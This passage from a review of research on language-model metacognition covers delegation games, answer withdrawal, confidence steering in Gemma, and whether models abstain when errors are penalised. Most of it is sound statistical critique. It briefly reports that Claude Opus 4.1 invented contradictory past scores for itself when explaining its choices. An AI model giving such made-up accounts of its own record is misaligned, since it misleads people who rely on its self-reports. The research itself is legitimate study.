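With four options, entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one and 2 when it divides it equally. Its partial correlation with the choice reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Like Koriat and Goldsmith's students, the models followed their confidence more closely than they followed its accuracy, though apparently much more loosely than the students did. (The two studies use different statistics, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.)

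Newer models generally did better, but a model's overall ability did not predict its performance well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher than either member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. The newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 did poorly. When free to explain its choices, it sometimes invented a past score for itself, giving 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

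Reluctance to delegate makes these comparisons harder to interpret, because it lowers the correlation between delegating and being wrong even if a model chooses well which questions to delegate. Nearly all the models delegated more when the teammate was better, but some rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record. OpenAI's models almost always showed a bias towards answering, and GPT-5 had the strongest. Ackerman suspects this bias comes from training after the initial learning from text. To see its effect, suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong and delegates only five, all from those 50. The ordinary correlation is then only 0.23.

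How hard a question looked also strongly influenced the models' choices, often as much as correctness or entropy did, and the models sometimes used this cue badly. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. In a simpler game, models could pass instead of delegating, and they gained one point for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer. Their choices in this game tracked the estimated difficulty for people even more closely. Having a teammate therefore seems to reduce the models' reliance on how hard a question looks, but does not remove it.

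Ackerman's statistical controls are weaker than Hampton's experimental ones. Hampton could remove the memory by showing no picture, whereas Ackerman did not change what the models knew and could adjust only for measured cues. A model might still use some other feature to recognise a kind of question it usually gets wrong. Response competition is also possible, because the option to delegate competes with the answers for the model's next token. In a version of the game where models chose whether to answer before giving any answer, the choices of a selected group of models still mostly followed their baseline entropy, but less closely, so competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

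### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gives the model a question from the baseline test, tells it that its earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one. The prompt does not include the earlier answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it.

Models also change their answers for no good reason. In the Delegate Game, nearly 30% of the answers that models chose to give differed from their baseline answers. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version in which the prompt said that the earlier response had been lost and asked the model to choose again. If a model changes a share $n$ of its answers under the neutral prompt and $g$ in the game, its score is

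$$\text{lift} = \frac{g - n}{1 - n}$$

A model that changes 30% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 65% in the game has a lift of 0.5. Many models had a positive lift, but even the best changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

A model could raise its lift without anticipating anything, by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Ackerman tested these alternatives on the multiple-choice questions, using the models that returned token probabilities. If a model guesses at random, its new answers should be right no more often than chance. If it picks implausible options, it should not favour its second choice from baseline, and if it adds noise, its entropy should rise. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed all three tests on both question sets, although OpenAI's models were among the most reluctant to delegate.

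All the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline, but a model that could predict its own answer should be able to avoid a confident answer at least as easily as a doubtful one. One possible explanation is that a confident answer is hard to suppress even when the model has been told it is wrong. Success in this game is weak evidence about whether confidence governs abstention, because avoiding one's own answer requires predicting that answer, not estimating how likely it is to be right.

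### Keep or withdraw

Cacioli's battery of tests for language models borrows from the human and animal tests. It has 524 items in six tasks, which cover learning rules about invented objects, judging confidence, social reasoning, attention, comparing quantities and seeking help. In the first five tasks, the model answers, keeps or withdraws its answer, and then chooses whether to bet on it. In the sixth, the model first chooses whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earns full credit without a hint and half credit with one, and declining earns a quarter.

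Five models kept at least 95% of their answers, a profile Cacioli calls "blanket confidence": Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 80B. Only DeepSeek R1 showed "blanket withdrawal", retracting 91% to 99% of its answers even though almost all the ones that counted towards its accuracy were right. Eight models mainly withdrew wrong answers, a profile called "selective sensitivity", and the other six fit none of these profiles consistently. The table shows how five models behaved before and after answering, with the withdrawal figures averaged over the first five tasks.

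| Model | Withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus rate on right ones | Help-seeking items answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +39.4 points | 98.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +31.6 points | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | +27.9 points | 98.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +10.9 points | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1.0 points | at least 97% |

Some of the differences rest on very few errors. Sonnet's score ranged from +8.3 points on one task to +93.0 on the comparison of quantities. But it made only two mistakes in those 88 comparisons (97.7% accuracy), so the +93.0 depends on how it handled those two. Without that task, its average falls from +39.4 to about +26. Moving the classification cut-offs by five points also changes the profile of nine or ten of the 20 models.

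Cacioli reads blanket confidence as monitoring without control, but it could equally come from a lack of monitoring. Under Koriat and Goldsmith's framework, it is also possible that monitoring and control both work, but the model withdraws an answer only when its confidence is very low. The sample items in the battery set no penalty for keeping a wrong answer, so there is little reason to withdraw one unless the model's confidence in it is close to zero.

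The five models' high accuracy makes these explanations harder to tell apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 17 errors on the 362 items outside the confidence and help-seeking tasks. Even if it had withdrawn exactly those 17 answers, it would have kept 95%. Its high keep rate is therefore unremarkable, and the evidence for poor selection is the −1.0 point difference, which is based on a small number of errors.

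Other results in the battery show that monitoring failures can produce the same behaviour. On six trick questions about invented objects, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept every answer and bet on it. These 17 must include at least five of the eight selective models. Since the selective models withdraw wrong answers on other questions, the more likely explanation is that they did not detect these errors, much as Koriat and Goldsmith's students confidently volunteered wrong answers to the deceptive questions.

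The help-seeking task raises a similar problem. Cacioli says that Sonnet and GPT-5.4 monitor their answers without regulating their approach, because they answered 98.6% of the items directly. But a hint halves the credit, so answering directly is better whenever the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Sonnet was right on about 92% of the items it answered directly and GPT-5.4 on about 85%. They may therefore have regulated their behaviour sensibly and had little reason to ask for a hint. Testing this would require knowing how confident they were on the items they got wrong.

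### What opting out can establish

Selective opting out is evidence of both monitoring and control, and it puts a minimum on how good the monitoring must be. Let $w_1$ be the rate at which a model withdraws wrong answers and $w_0$ the rate for right ones. If the decision depends on some signal, and nothing else in the decision distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the best possible use of that signal must have

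$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{1 + (w_1 - w_0)}{2}$$

In the 100-question example, the model that declined the questions it was less confident about had a difference of 62.5 points, which gives a minimum AUROC of 0.81. This is exactly the AUROC of its confidence. Sonnet's average difference of 39.4 points gives a minimum of about 0.70. A difference of zero gives a minimum of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, but it sets no upper limit, because a model with an excellent confidence signal would also have a difference of zero if it didn't use that signal to decide when to decline.

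The minimum applies to whatever information the model used, which may be the visible difficulty of the question rather than its own confidence. Researchers without access to a model's activations can narrow this down by measuring confidence on every question before offering the choice, as Koriat and Goldsmith did. They can also change what the model knows, for instance by adding the needed fact to some prompts, which would be the counterpart of Hampton's trials with no picture. If a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and the penalty for errors is substantial, but the model still answers everything, there is a strong case that it fails to use its confidence to control when it answers.

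It is harder to show from behaviour alone that confidence causes the choice to opt out. Adding a fact to a language model's prompt raises its confidence, but also changes the text the model bases its decision on. Metcalfe and Finn shifted people's judgements without changing their memory. Researchers can attempt this more directly in a language model with public weights by changing its activations while keeping the question the same, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did in their abstention experiments.

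## Experiments that change a model's confidence and measure abstention

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a language model's confidence determines if it answers or abstains. In Phase 1, models had to answer every question, which gave a measure of their confidence. In Phase 2, the same models could abstain on the same questions. In Phase 3, the researchers altered one model's activations to raise or lower its confidence, and in Phase 4 they told the models to answer only above a stated level of confidence.

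The researchers converted questions from SimpleQA to multiple choice, with one right answer and three wrong ones: one similar to the right answer, one less similar and one unrelated. For example, the options for a question about who won an engineering award were three people and "Golden Gate". The researchers used 1,000 questions to calibrate the models' probabilities and another 1,000 for the experiments.

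### Adding an option to abstain

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the Phase 1 questions correctly. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of its chosen option after temperature scaling. Phase 1 had no option to abstain, so a decision to abstain could not affect this confidence measure.

In Phase 2, the models could also abstain by choosing option 5. According to the prompt, some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and the model should choose 5 if it did not see a clearly correct one. Every question actually had a correct answer. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly.

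The researchers described these choices with a logistic rule:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C$ is the model's confidence in Phase 1. $D$ is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each time, so a higher $D$ means an easier question. If $\beta_C$ is negative, the model abstains less as its confidence rises, and a larger $|\beta_C|$ means a sharper drop. The researchers call $1/|\beta_C|$ the policy temperature. With confidence as the only predictor, GPT-4o's $\beta_C$ was −4.87, which gives a policy temperature of about 0.2. Near the point where GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain, raising its confidence by 10 percentage points lowers the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

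Kumaran and colleagues put this indifference point at about 77% confidence, but their published coefficients give a lower figure. When confidence is the only predictor, dividing the intercept (2.746) by the size of the confidence coefficient (4.871) gives about 56%. This discrepancy doesn't affect the direction or strength of the relationship, but it does affect whether one can claim that GPT-4o needs high confidence before it answers.

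They also compared confidence with three other possible explanations: the question's difficulty, how closely it matched passages retrieved from a body of text, and its wording and topic, summarised by ten numbers from a sentence-embedding model. After they rescaled the predictors to have the same spread, the coefficient for confidence was 0.99 in size, compared with 0.11 for difficulty, 0.10 for the retrieval score and 0.11 for the strongest of the ten embedding numbers.

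Confidence's tenfold advantage over the embedding component is probably a mistake. The component's coefficient has a standard error of 0.026, but with 1,000 questions a properly rescaled predictor cannot have one below about 0.063, so the component seems to be on a different scale from the other predictors. On the same scale, its coefficient would be at least 0.25, and the coefficient for confidence would be at most four times as large. Confidence is still clearly the best predictor tested.

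The other three models showed the same pattern, with very different abstention rates.

| Model | Right in Phase 1 | Abstained in Phase 2 | Right among answers given in Phase 2 | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% (or 56%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 60.5% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 73.1% | 68% |

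For Gemma and Qwen, the published shares of right and wrong answers imply slightly lower accuracy in Phase 2, at 57.1% and 71.4%.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, which would have left little data for fitting a curve. However, a model that rarely abstains is also the most likely to have a confidence signal that it does not use. The finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore covers only models that abstained often enough to study.

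### Why accuracy rose so little

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 5.4 percentage points higher than in Phase 1. Assuming its answers would have been the same in both phases, it declined about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. This 10-point difference is small for a model whose confidence is supposed to control its choices. The assumption is only approximately true, since GPT-4o's Phase 1 choice remained the most likely of the four answers in 82% of Phase 2 trials.

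One possible reason is that its confidence was a poorer guide than the AUROC of 0.90 suggests. Kumaran and colleagues report that figure with the calibration results, but their supplement gives 0.746 for the 1,000 questions in the experiment. The other three models show similar drops, from 0.81–0.89 to 0.63–0.70. The two sets of figures may come from different questions, but with samples of this size, chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

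This rough estimate of how much accuracy GPT-4o could have gained assumes that its confidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If GPT-4o had declined exactly the 56.6% of questions on which it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 94% with an AUROC of 0.90, or about 82% with an AUROC of 0.746. With the lower AUROC and an abstention rule as gradual as the one the researchers fitted, its accuracy would have been about 72%, close to the actual 69.1%.

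The gain was therefore small partly because monitoring was weak, but in large part because control was loose. GPT-4o often answered when its confidence was low and abstained when it was high. Its choices followed its confidence much less closely than the students' choices followed theirs in Koriat and Goldsmith's study.

The prompt may have contributed to this. It instructed the model to abstain if no option looked clearly correct and warned that the right answer might be missing, so a model could comply by judging the list of options rather than its own knowledge. The prompt also encouraged caution ("It's better to be safe than sorry"), and DeepSeek declined to answer 82% of the questions but gained only nine points in accuracy.

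### What log-probability confidence leaves out

Confidence was the best of the tested predictors, but left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. The researchers measured fit with a pseudo-$R^2$, which is 0 for a rule that always predicts the average abstention rate and rises towards 1 as predictions improve. For GPT-4o, confidence alone scored 0.106.

Verbal confidence ratings, which the researchers collected without offering an option to abstain, improved predictions of abstention. For GPT-4o, predicting abstention from difficulty, retrieval score and wording gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.044. This rose to 0.153 with log-probability confidence added, 0.148 with verbal confidence added instead, and 0.215 with both. In all four models, each confidence measure improved the predictions even when the other was already included. Verbal confidence helped even though it barely separated right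 answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60.

Temperature scaling also improved the fit. With the same controls, GPT-4o's unscaled probabilities gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of only 0.063. Unscaled probabilities tend to bunch near 1, and scaling spreads them out, which makes a logistic curve easier to fit. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o has access to the calibrated probabilities.

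The researchers then looked for information about abstention in Gemma's activations. Using the Phase 1 prompt, which did not mention abstaining, they recorded activations at the colon after "Answer", just before the model gives its choice. These activations predicted both verbal and log-probability confidence, and adding either measure to the activations barely improved predictions of the other. Activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither measure. The signal therefore forms as the model processes the options and isn't simply a response to the question's topic.

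The same activations also predicted whether Gemma would abstain when given the chance in Phase 2. Log-probability confidence predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.68, verbal confidence with 0.64 and the two together with 0.72. After the researchers removed what these two measures could explain, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Controlling for the probabilities of all four answers and how widely they were spread lowered this only to 0.75.

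Much of what determines whether Gemma abstains is therefore present before it answers, but neither confidence measure captures it. This extra information does not seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right. The researchers trained a probe to predict correctness from the same activations, and its best AUROC was only 0.59. After they removed what the two confidence measures explained, the probe's scores predicted abstention no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what the extra information is. It could be a kind of confidence that neither measure captures well, or a general readiness to decline that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

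### Steering Gemma

So far, the evidence supports the second of the four claims, that confidence predicts the choice. Phase 3 tests the third, that changing confidence changes the choice. The researchers used Gemma 3 27B because they needed access to the model's activations.

They began with Phase 2 trials in which Gemma had chosen the right answer, so that the steering direction would not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. For each trial they computed a margin, the calibrated probability of the most likely answer minus that of abstaining:

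$$m = \max_{i \in \{1,\dots,4\}} C_i - C_{\text{abstain}}$$

They ranked the trials by margin and took 25 from the top 75 and 25 from the bottom 75, choosing them so that neither group favoured a particular option number. Gemma's average confidence in its answer was 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group. They computed the steering direction from the two groups' activations at the last token of the prompt.

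The researchers then gave Gemma 500 other questions and added or subtracted the direction at one layer at a time, with strengths from 0.5 to 2. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Steering had the largest effect around layer 31 of 62. Across layers 30 to 40, Gemma abstained on an average of 66.5% of the questions under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

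Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered changed much less than the share it answered. It was 59.2% when Gemma answered a third of all questions and 53.7% when it answered 93%. Steering changed how often Gemma answered without making it much better at choosing which questions to answer. That would be expected whether the direction lowers confidence on all questions or makes abstaining more attractive.

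To distinguish these explanations, the researchers ran a mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause among the routes it might take. Their first proposed route was a redistribution of confidence. They measured it as the change in the highest answer probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining:

$$M_1 = \Delta \max_i C_i - \Delta C_{\text{abstain}}$$

The second was a shift in policy. The researchers fitted two curves relating the highest answer probability to abstention, one without steering and one with it. They measured each trial's policy shift as the difference between the curves at that trial's confidence.

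The effect through each route is the change that steering causes in the measure, multiplied by the change in the log-odds of abstaining per unit change in the measure.

| Route | Effect of steering on the measure | Effect of the measure on log-odds of abstaining | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence redistribution | 0.107 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |

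The total effect was −0.82 per unit of steering strength, so the two routes appear to account for 93% of it. However, a direct effect of −0.32 remained after the researchers controlled for both routes, and the three effects sum to −1.09, more than the total. Kumaran and colleagues point out that effects in a logistic model need not add up to the total. The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to each route's importance.

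The researchers checked whether question difficulty could explain the result, since easier questions might both respond more strongly to steering and lead to fewer abstentions. When they controlled for difficulty, the share attributed to confidence redistribution was about 71%, whether they measured difficulty with GPT-4o's results or Gemma's own.

### How much of the steering result is built in

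The mediation analysis has a more basic problem. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than every answer, which is when the margin was negative. $M_1$ is the change in that margin, so any intervention that makes Gemma switch between answering and abstaining must change $M_1$, whether or not it has anything to do with confidence.

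Suppose Gemma gives a probability of 0.30 to its top answer, 0.30 to the other three answers combined and 0.40 to abstaining, so it abstains. An intervention then lowers the probability of abstaining to 0.10 without changing the ratios between the answers' probabilities. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the top answer rises to 0.45 and the other three rise to 0.45 combined, so Gemma now answers.

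The favourite's share of the probability given to the four answers is still half, so Gemma is no more confident than before that this answer is better than the others. Yet $M_1$ is 0.15 + 0.30, or 0.45, which the analysis would count as a large redistribution of confidence. The researchers also found a strong correlation (−0.89) between changes in the highest answer probability and changes in the probability of abstaining. This is not good evidence of a confidence mechanism either, because when one probability falls, the others must rise.

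Kumaran and colleagues' analysis of Phase 4 supports this objection. They conclude that confidence measured when the model can abstain already reflects its decision, so they use Phase 1 confidence instead. But $M_1$ uses probabilities from prompts that include the option to abstain, so by the same reasoning it may partly be a result of the decision rather than its cause.

A better measure would leave out the probability of abstaining and rescale the probabilities of the four answers to add up to 1. Kumaran and colleagues do this when they compare answers between Phases 1 and 2, but not in the mediation analysis. If steering towards high confidence made the most probable answer more probable relative to the other three, that would be evidence that steering changes more than the model's tendency to abstain.

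The steering direction has a related problem, because the researchers selected its trials partly by the probability of abstaining. That probability averaged 0.12 in the high-confidence group and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. Gemma's confidence in its answer also differed between the groups. Based on the group averages, the most likely answer had about 73% of the probability not assigned to abstaining in the high-confidence group and 40% in the low-confidence group. The direction therefore probably contains information about confidence as well as a tendency to answer, and the experiment can't show which one changes Gemma's behaviour.

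Kumaran and colleagues defend taking their steering direction from Phase 2 by arguing that a direction should come from the setting in which it will be used. In Phase 2, confidence is part of the decision about whether to answer, so a direction from that phase should capture the form of confidence that guides the decision. This is a good reason to expect the direction to work, but taking it from that phase also makes it harder to separate confidence from the decision.

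Evidence from another model suggests that a general tendency to abstain is a serious alternative explanation. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for directions behind three kinds of abstention in Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that shared a template and differed only in whether the question was ambiguous, whether it concerned something fictional that the model could not know about, or whether the request was harmful. They then computed the average difference in activations across 64 pairs of each kind.

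Steering along these directions changed how often Qwen abstained, and a direction from one kind of prompt also affected abstention on the other kinds. Random directions had no effect. A model can refuse a harmful request without doubting its own knowledge, so what the directions share is unlikely to be low confidence alone. Gemma's steering direction could contain a similar component, though Itai and colleagues did not test Gemma.

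Steering that works best in a model's middle layers is not necessarily acting on confidence. Itai and colleagues' directions worked best there, including the one for harmful requests. This weakens Kumaran and colleagues' suggestion that the peak in steering's effect in Gemma's middle layers shows that confidence is an internal variable, formed before the final output probabilities.

A later experiment removes part of the problem with the steering direction by deriving it from activations recorded before any option to abstain appeared. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that steering Gemma 4 along this direction still changed how often it abstained.

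The steering experiment is therefore strong evidence that something in Gemma's middle layers affects whether it abstains. There is weaker evidence that this something is confidence, and the 67% figure adds little to it.

Even a clean result would not show how confidence produces the choice. As in the Delegate Game, response competition is possible. If no answer has a strong lead, the model may choose "5" without separately comparing its confidence with a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues say that their two stages describe what the model computes, not how its components compute it. On that reading, response competition could still count as control, as long as the strength of the leading answer reflects how likely it is to be right.

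### Setting the threshold by instruction

In Phase 4, the researchers told the models which confidence threshold to use. The prompt asked the model to privately rate the chance that its answer was right, from 0 to 100. The model was told to give its answer if the rating was above a threshold $T$, and to choose option 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice if it was below. $T$ ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Because the threshold was given, Phase 4 doesn't test whether a model can work one out from the consequences of errors.

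The logistic rule now includes the threshold:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_T T + \beta_C C + \beta_D D)$$

Here $C$ is Phase 1 confidence in percent. Setting the probability to one half gives the threshold at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain:

$$T_{50} = -\frac{\beta_C}{\beta_T}\,C - \frac{\beta_0}{\beta_T} - \frac{\beta_D}{\beta_T}\,D$$

The first ratio, $-\beta_C/\beta_T$, is the scale, the number of points of threshold that one point of confidence offsets. The second, $-\beta_0/\beta_T$, is the shift, a general bias towards answering or abstaining. A model with calibrated confidence that followed the instruction perfectly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. Its policy temperature, now $1/\beta_T$, would be close to zero, because it would switch abruptly from answering to abstaining.

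GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At 80% confidence, leaving out the small term for difficulty,

$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times 80 - 97.6 = 46.4$$

At 80% confidence, GPT-4o should have answered at every threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. The shift from answering to abstaining was also gradual, with a policy temperature of 31 points. Under the fitted rule, GPT-4o abstains 18% of the time at a threshold of 0%, where it should always answer, and answers 15% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where it should always abstain.

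Kumaran and colleagues give similar figures for the other models, also without the difficulty term. Leaving out the term is equivalent to setting the difficulty score to 0, which means that GPT-4o got the question wrong in all 20 runs, so these figures strictly apply only to the hardest questions. The last column of the table adds the term for a question of average difficulty.

| Model | Scale | Shift | Policy temperature | $T_{50}$ at 80% confidence, as published | $T_{50}$ for an average question |
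|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 31.0 | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 | 29.3 | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 | 39.3 | 76% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 16.6 | 54% | 62% |

The correction matters most for DeepSeek. Its published figure of 76% is close to the ideal of 80%, and Kumaran and colleagues describe its decision rule as nearly perfectly calibrated. But on an average question, it was as likely to answer as to abstain even when the threshold was well above its confidence. Its rule was also the most gradual of the four.

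Kumaran and colleagues suggest two reasons for the departures from the ideal: the models may treat a wrong answer as worse than an unnecessary abstention, and their confidence may be poorly calibrated. The wording of the prompt could also have led the models to abstain too much. Choosing 5 meant asking another model that knew every answer, with no stated penalty, so a model would have reason to ask for help at any confidence below 100%.

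Both confidence and the instructed threshold influenced GPT-4o's choices. The threshold alone gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.105, and adding confidence raised it to 0.241. After rescaling, the two coefficients were nearly equal in size, at 1.03 for the threshold and 1.09 for confidence. Gemma followed the instruction more closely but used its confidence less. Its threshold alone gave a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.342, and adding confidence raised it only to 0.368.

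As in Phase 2, greater caution improved accuracy only modestly. Each ten-point increase in the threshold raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 points.

These results partly support the fourth claim, that choices respond properly to instructions as well as to confidence. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but they did not switch to abstaining at the right point. The fit also does not show that they compared confidence with the threshold. A model would fit the same equation if it had two independent tendencies, to abstain when a question seems doubtful and to abstain when the prompt contains a large number. A scale close to 1 would make a comparison more plausible, but the scales ranged from 0.66 to 1.80.

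Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the threshold changes how the models use confidence without changing the confidence itself, because Phase 1 confidence continued to predict abstention. But they measured that confidence before the models saw any threshold, so it could still predict abstention even if the instruction changed the models' confidence. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out smaller effects of this kind.

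Gemma's results also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the prompt that the other models received, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They did not select it for a link between abstention and confidence, so the selection does not directly create that link. But it favours a strong response to the threshold, so Gemma's result is closer to a best case than to typical behaviour. The chosen prompt was not the only one to produce frequent abstention, since 13 of the 20 paraphrases led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at the highest threshold.

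## Whether models answer less when errors cost more

In the instructed-threshold experiments, Kumaran and colleagues told models how confident they had to be before answering. A harder test of the fourth claim, that choices respond properly to stakes, is to tell the model only the penalty for an error and let it work out the threshold.

### The rational threshold

Under the scoring rule from the 100-question example (1 point for a right answer, $-\lambda$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining), an answer with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of

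$$E = c - (1-c)\lambda = (1+\lambda)\left(c - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)$$

The expected score from answering, $c - \lambda(1 - c)$, is positive only when the model's confidence $c$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty $\lambda$ of 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. A model with a confidence of 0.85 should then abstain, although it is probably right, because its expected score from answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65.

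The same rule can be written as a reward for abstaining. Adding $\lambda$ to every score and dividing by $1+\lambda$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ for abstaining. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to giving 75% credit for "I don't know".

People respond to such penalties. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's study raised their thresholds under the larger penalty, but by slightly less than the rule requires.

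### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran this test on ten language models with a framework called RiskEval. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which is very hard, GPQA Diamond, which is hard, and GSM8K, which is easy for current models. The models saw the scoring rule in the prompt and had to give either an answer with a numerical confidence or the word "ABSTAIN". The penalty ranged from 0.1 to 100, which moves the rational threshold from 0.09 to 0.99, but the prompt never mentioned a threshold.

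The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence barely changed. On HLE, Gemini 3 Flash's confidence averaged 0.886 across all penalties and 0.888 across penalties of 10 or more. It was reasonable for confidence to stay steady, because a larger penalty doesn't change the chance of making an error, but the models should have answered less often as the penalty rose.

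Wang and colleagues measured the mismatch in two ways. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's decision agrees with the rational rule applied to its own stated confidence. Normalised regret is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the two disagree, and zero when they agree:

$$\bar{R} = \left|\,c - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right| \quad \text{if the decision breaks the rule}$$

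A model that answers at confidence 0.85 under a penalty of 10 has a normalised regret of 0.91 − 0.85, or about 0.06. Multiplying this regret by $1+\lambda$ gives the expected loss of 0.65 points.

They also calculated what each model would have scored if an outside program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are divided by $1+\lambda$, so a perfect model would score at most 0.09, and a model that always abstains would score 0.

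| Test and model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Score, model decides | Score, rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| HLE, GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| HLE, GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| HLE, Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.03 | −0.79 | −0.37 |
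| GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.06 | 0.007 |
| GPQA, GPT-5 mini | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.007 |
| GPQA, GPT-5 nano | 0.68 | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.28 | −0.27 | 0.000 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.26 | −0.03 |

A model can have high policy consistency and still perform badly. Of the four models, Qwen3-Next Thinking has the highest consistency and the lowest regret on HLE, but also the worst score. Its confidence ratings were so high that the rule often required it to answer. A model that claimed to be certain of everything and answered everything would have perfect consistency.

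### Is the stated confidence the right yardstick?

On HLE, the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. Imposing the rule raised all ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69, but all still scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The gains therefore show that the models answered too often, but provide little evidence about whether their stated confidence was worth following.

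GPQA gives stronger evidence, because poor calibration cannot explain the result there. GPT-5 nano's confidence had an ECE of only 0.09 and averaged 0.68, so it was right on roughly two questions in three. At a penalty of 10, a model with that accuracy loses more than two points per question if it answers everything. GPT-5 nano answered almost every question, even though under the rule it should have abstained on nearly all of them.

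On GSM8K, however, the same model did slightly better by ignoring its stated confidence. That confidence averaged 0.81, but the model's accuracy was much higher, and imposing the rule at high penalties lowered its score from 0.005 to 0.002.

That result fits another objection, raised by Wang and colleagues themselves, that the confidence a model states may not be the signal behind its decision. Ackerman found evidence of this in the Delegate Game. For most models, choices to answer or delegate followed the entropy of the baseline answer more closely than self-reported confidence did. The self-reports depended more on how hard a question looked.

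A hidden signal could make policy consistency misleading, but it would not easily explain the flat abstention rates. If a model compared any fixed signal with the rational threshold, it would abstain more as that threshold rose from 0.09 to 0.99, unless the signal was above 0.99 on nearly every question, including the many that the model got wrong. This is possible, since GPT-4o's raw token probabilities also cluster near 1. But it would mean that the models' monitoring was too poor to guide a decision at these stakes, so the fourth claim would not hold for them either way.

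### Working out the threshold

A model could also fail because it doesn't use the penalty to set how confident it must be before answering. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* with six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble among four options under the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could reason about payoffs, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a question.

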